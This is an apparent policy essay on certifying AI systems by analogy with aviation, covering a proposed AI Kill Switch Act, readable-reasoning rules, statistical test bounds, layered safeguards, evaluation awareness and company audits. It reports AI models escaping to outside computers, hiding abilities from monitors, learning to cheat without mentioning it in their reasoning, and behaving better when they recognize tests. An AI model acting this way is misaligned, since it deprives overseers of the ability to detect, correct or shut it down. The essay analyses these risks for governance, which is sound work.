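*Certified Safe* also supported its choice of model by noting that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. That was before the 2025 collision near Washington. The jet's collision-avoidance equipment worked as its standard required in that accident, so a product can meet every requirement and still leave a danger that the requirements do not cover.

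### A working shutdown capability

An off switch is one of the simplest features a certificate could require. The draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require one for the largest commercial systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. In a statement from Lieu's office, Moran described the aim as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

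The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill would apply to a company that operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would leave out a company whose only such system was new, because that system would have earned nothing the year before. The department could close this gap when it revised the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

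A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the system from running
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down completely.

It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include deliberate interference with a shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

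After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response. In writing the rules, it would have to consider measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether those measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

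This is a performance standard. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 within hours suggests that most companies covered by the standard could meet it easily. A yearly drill in which a company shuts down a running system and records how long it takes would be enough to check the ordinary case.

The difficult case is a model that has copied itself or started programs on somebody else's computers. The bill treats a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, but switching off the developer's servers would not stop a copy running elsewhere. The company would have to prevent the copying, which is much harder to certify than an off switch.

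The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only incidents outside "structured testing", and the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment. The draft also defines a covered system by its development cost alone, and the requirement to serve customers applies to the company rather than the system. But if Congress wants the power to cover escapes from tests, writing that into the bill would be safer. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

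### Reasoning that people can read

A rule could also fix how a model reasons. Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer. When a problem is too long for the model to solve in one pass, some of the work has to go through this text. A person or another AI system can read the steps and look for a plan to deceive someone or cheat on a task. This could let developers stop a harmful action before it happens, and they have few other ways to learn why a model did something.

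Other designs could keep the intermediate steps as numbers. A word or word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, because log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6. A list of 4,000 internal numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits. Much of that capacity might be useless, but a model that passed such lists from one step to the next would not have to put all its work into words. It might reason better or faster, but nobody could read its reasoning directly.

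Written reasoning is already an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. These figures may understate how useful written reasoning is for detecting more serious misbehaviour, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but may need to write out a long plan.

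In the same year, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalized the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the results don't show how reliable written reasoning was in late 2026.

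They do suggest that a rule requiring models to reason in English would be too weak. A better rule would require a monitor reading the text to catch a certain share of deliberately planted misbehaviour without raising too many false alarms. The regulator would also have to know how the developer trained the model, because a developer could make the reasoning look harmless by penalizing suspicious text. Examining the finished model would not be enough, just as the FAA does not rely on a sound design to show that the factory is building it correctly.

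Such a rule would be harder to maintain the more another design outperformed the permitted ones. The 60-minute rule restricted twins despite their lower fuel use, but airlines could still cross the Atlantic with three or four engines, and they could not hide a scheduled flight that broke the rule. But an AI developer could use an unreadable model inside the company without outsiders noticing, and a foreign competitor could release one. If the new design were only slightly cheaper, most companies selling in a regulated market would probably comply. If it made a large difference to research or software development, I expect governments would come under heavy pressure to allow it.

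The history of twin-engine aircraft also suggests a way to relax the rule. Readable reasoning could be the default, and a developer could use another design after showing that its monitors caught at least as much misbehaviour. *Certified Safe* would allow similar scrutiny by letting the regulator examine a model below the computing threshold if its architecture was unfamiliar.

### How many tests would be enough

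Any numerical requirement needs a test that can show whether a model meets it. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that would leave only a 5 percent chance of such a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

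Passing 3,000 trials without a failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, that a model fails no more than about once in 1,000 trials. Showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that in aviation a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They found no major AI framework that states an acceptable risk as a number.

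AI developers can at least run many trials at once. Running in parallel, 10,000 copies of a model could complete three billion one-minute trials in about seven months, but three billion four-hour trials would take them 137 years.

The regulator would also have to choose what to count. At a failure rate of one in a billion, a service that answered a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. That rate would be excellent for rude answers but unacceptable for working instructions for a biological weapon. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. AI regulators have much less experience to base such a figure on.

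Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, and that a statistical test then check the system against them. Their test makes small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or a formula can convert them into one, researchers can estimate the chance of a failure that never occurred in the test. In tests on small collision-avoidance neural networks of about 300 neurons each, the estimates came within 1 percent of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

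The saving comes from assuming the shape of the curve, an assumption that Levy and Perl acknowledge does not always hold. To combine results from many inputs, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true value. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 1.36/√*n*. A margin of one percentage point needs about 18,400 inputs, and a margin of one in a billion would need nearly two billion billion. The method also does not cover deliberate attacks. It could help certify the everyday reliability of a narrow system, but it cannot show that a general-purpose model almost never does something catastrophic.

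### What could replace component failure rates

Aviation engineers do not fly an aircraft for three billion hours either. They divide it into parts, measure how often each part fails and calculate how often the failures would coincide. If a function is lost only when three independent parts fail, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of losing it in a given hour is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

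To show that a part fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need to run it for about 3,000 hours without a failure, so they could test all three parts in roughly 9,000 hours.

Certification uses a different argument for software, because the same program makes the same mistake in every copy. Under aviation's software standard, DO-178C, engineers working on the most critical software must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under the standard failed, but this does not cover software that correctly implements a bad specification, as happened on the 737 MAX.

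Engineers cannot connect a neural network's behaviour to requirements in this way, because developers train it on data instead of writing each step. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes a European aviation report that found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper promotes Zietsman's own framework for the documents that govern AI systems, but the difficulty it describes is widely recognized.

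Layers of protection may be the nearest thing an AI system has to separate components. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check its answers with a classifier, monitor its actions, limit its access to tools and networks, and require a person to approve important steps. If three layers each missed one dangerous action in 1,000, and their misses were independent, one in a billion would get through all three.

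The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently, as it was for twin-engine aircraft. A model and the classifier that checks it may have learned from similar data, so one cleverly worded request may get past both. Suppose that 1 percent of the actions that get past the first layer also get past the other two for the same reason. The overall rate would then be about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the rate calculated for independent layers. Attackers make such shared failures more likely because they search for requests that defeat every layer and then reuse them. A capable model might also look for a way around its monitors.

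Layers that work differently should fail more independently. A computer with no network connection blocks an attack however persuasive the model is, while a second language model might be persuaded. A regulator would still need evidence from attacks on the complete system, and could not just multiply the failure rates of its parts.

### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but even small differences between the two can affect its behavior. In research that Levy and Perl cite, minor changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

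It would be worse if the model could detect that it was being tested. *Certified Safe* compares this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen put devices in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee told them against his supervisors' orders. An AI developer could do something similar with a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker model until someone enters a password.

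A model might also behave differently in tests even if its developer didn't instruct it to. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. In a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognizes a test could behave better in it, but won't necessarily do so.

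Suppose a model always behaved well when it recognized a test, and it recognized 99 percent of them. Only about 30 of 3,000 trials would give any information about its behaviour in use. If it passed all 30, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10 percent, rather than the apparent 0.1 percent from all 3,000 trials.

The secret tests in *Certified Safe* would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the examination, but the model might still notice that the situation was artificial. Testers can reduce this risk by building tests from records of real use and by continuing to monitor the model after release. Readable reasoning would also help, because a model may write that it suspects a test, though it could also suspect one without writing so.

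### Certifying the company

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by examining the company as well as the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers, perhaps identified by their annual spending on AI research. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

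They object to rules for individual models mainly because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. A finished product may combine several models with other software, and its abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses while running. The threshold also becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* itself notes that a late-2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

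Rules for companies could also cover practices that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how a developer protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. Such rules could have applied to OpenAI while it was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, because financial products change too quickly to approve each one.

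The drawback is that a small company may build a dangerous model cheaply, especially after larger ones have shown how. A well-run company can also build a dangerous product. Aviation regulators approve companies too, but an aircraft design still needs its own type certificate. The AI Kill Switch Act combines tests of the system's cost and the company's revenue.

Somebody would have to inspect these companies, and a new agency might struggle to hire enough experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions. It defines four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less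 on the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees could face some of the pressure that Boeing's engineers faced when they made findings for the FAA. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a separate body to supervise the auditors. These measures would help, but the regulator would still need its own specialists, as the FAA does when it delegates.

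### Acting too early or too late

Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, has urged AI developers and governments not to wait for a catastrophe, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Medicine offers an example of the harm waiting can do. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a toxic solvent and killed more than 100 people. Members of Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time, but Congress did not pass one until the following year.

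Acting early can also do harm, as it did to small airports when the FAA committed to the Microwave Landing System. An AI rule that required a set score on a particular test could become outdated even faster, because models reach top scores on most tests within a few years. Companies would then spend money on passing the test while newer dangers went unexamined.

The risk of choosing badly is smaller for some features than for others. Nearly any AI service should have a reliable way to shut down, whatever design comes next. A requirement for readable reasoning is more likely to exclude a better design, but it would be much easier to introduce while most reasoning models still write their reasoning in words. If developers first built their products around unreadable reasoning, a later rule would force them to replace systems their customers depended on, much as airlines had to install TCAS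 II in aircraft already in service.

Performance standards with review dates could limit the damage from a poor choice. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, includes a yearly review of which companies and systems it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to a system. Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools engineers use in certification. Zietsman explains that if a tool's working environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent or have the tool approved again.

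A review date also needs a default in case the authority misses it. If the requirement then expires, companies that dislike it can gain by delaying the review, but if it continues, an outdated rule may stay in force for years. It would make sense to keep a requirement for a shutdown capability until the regulator replaces it, because an unnecessary off switch is a small burden. The regulator could also keep a requirement for readable reasoning but let any developer propose an alternative in the meantime. The deadline would also have to hold under political pressure, unlike the one that Congress lifted for the 737 MAX.
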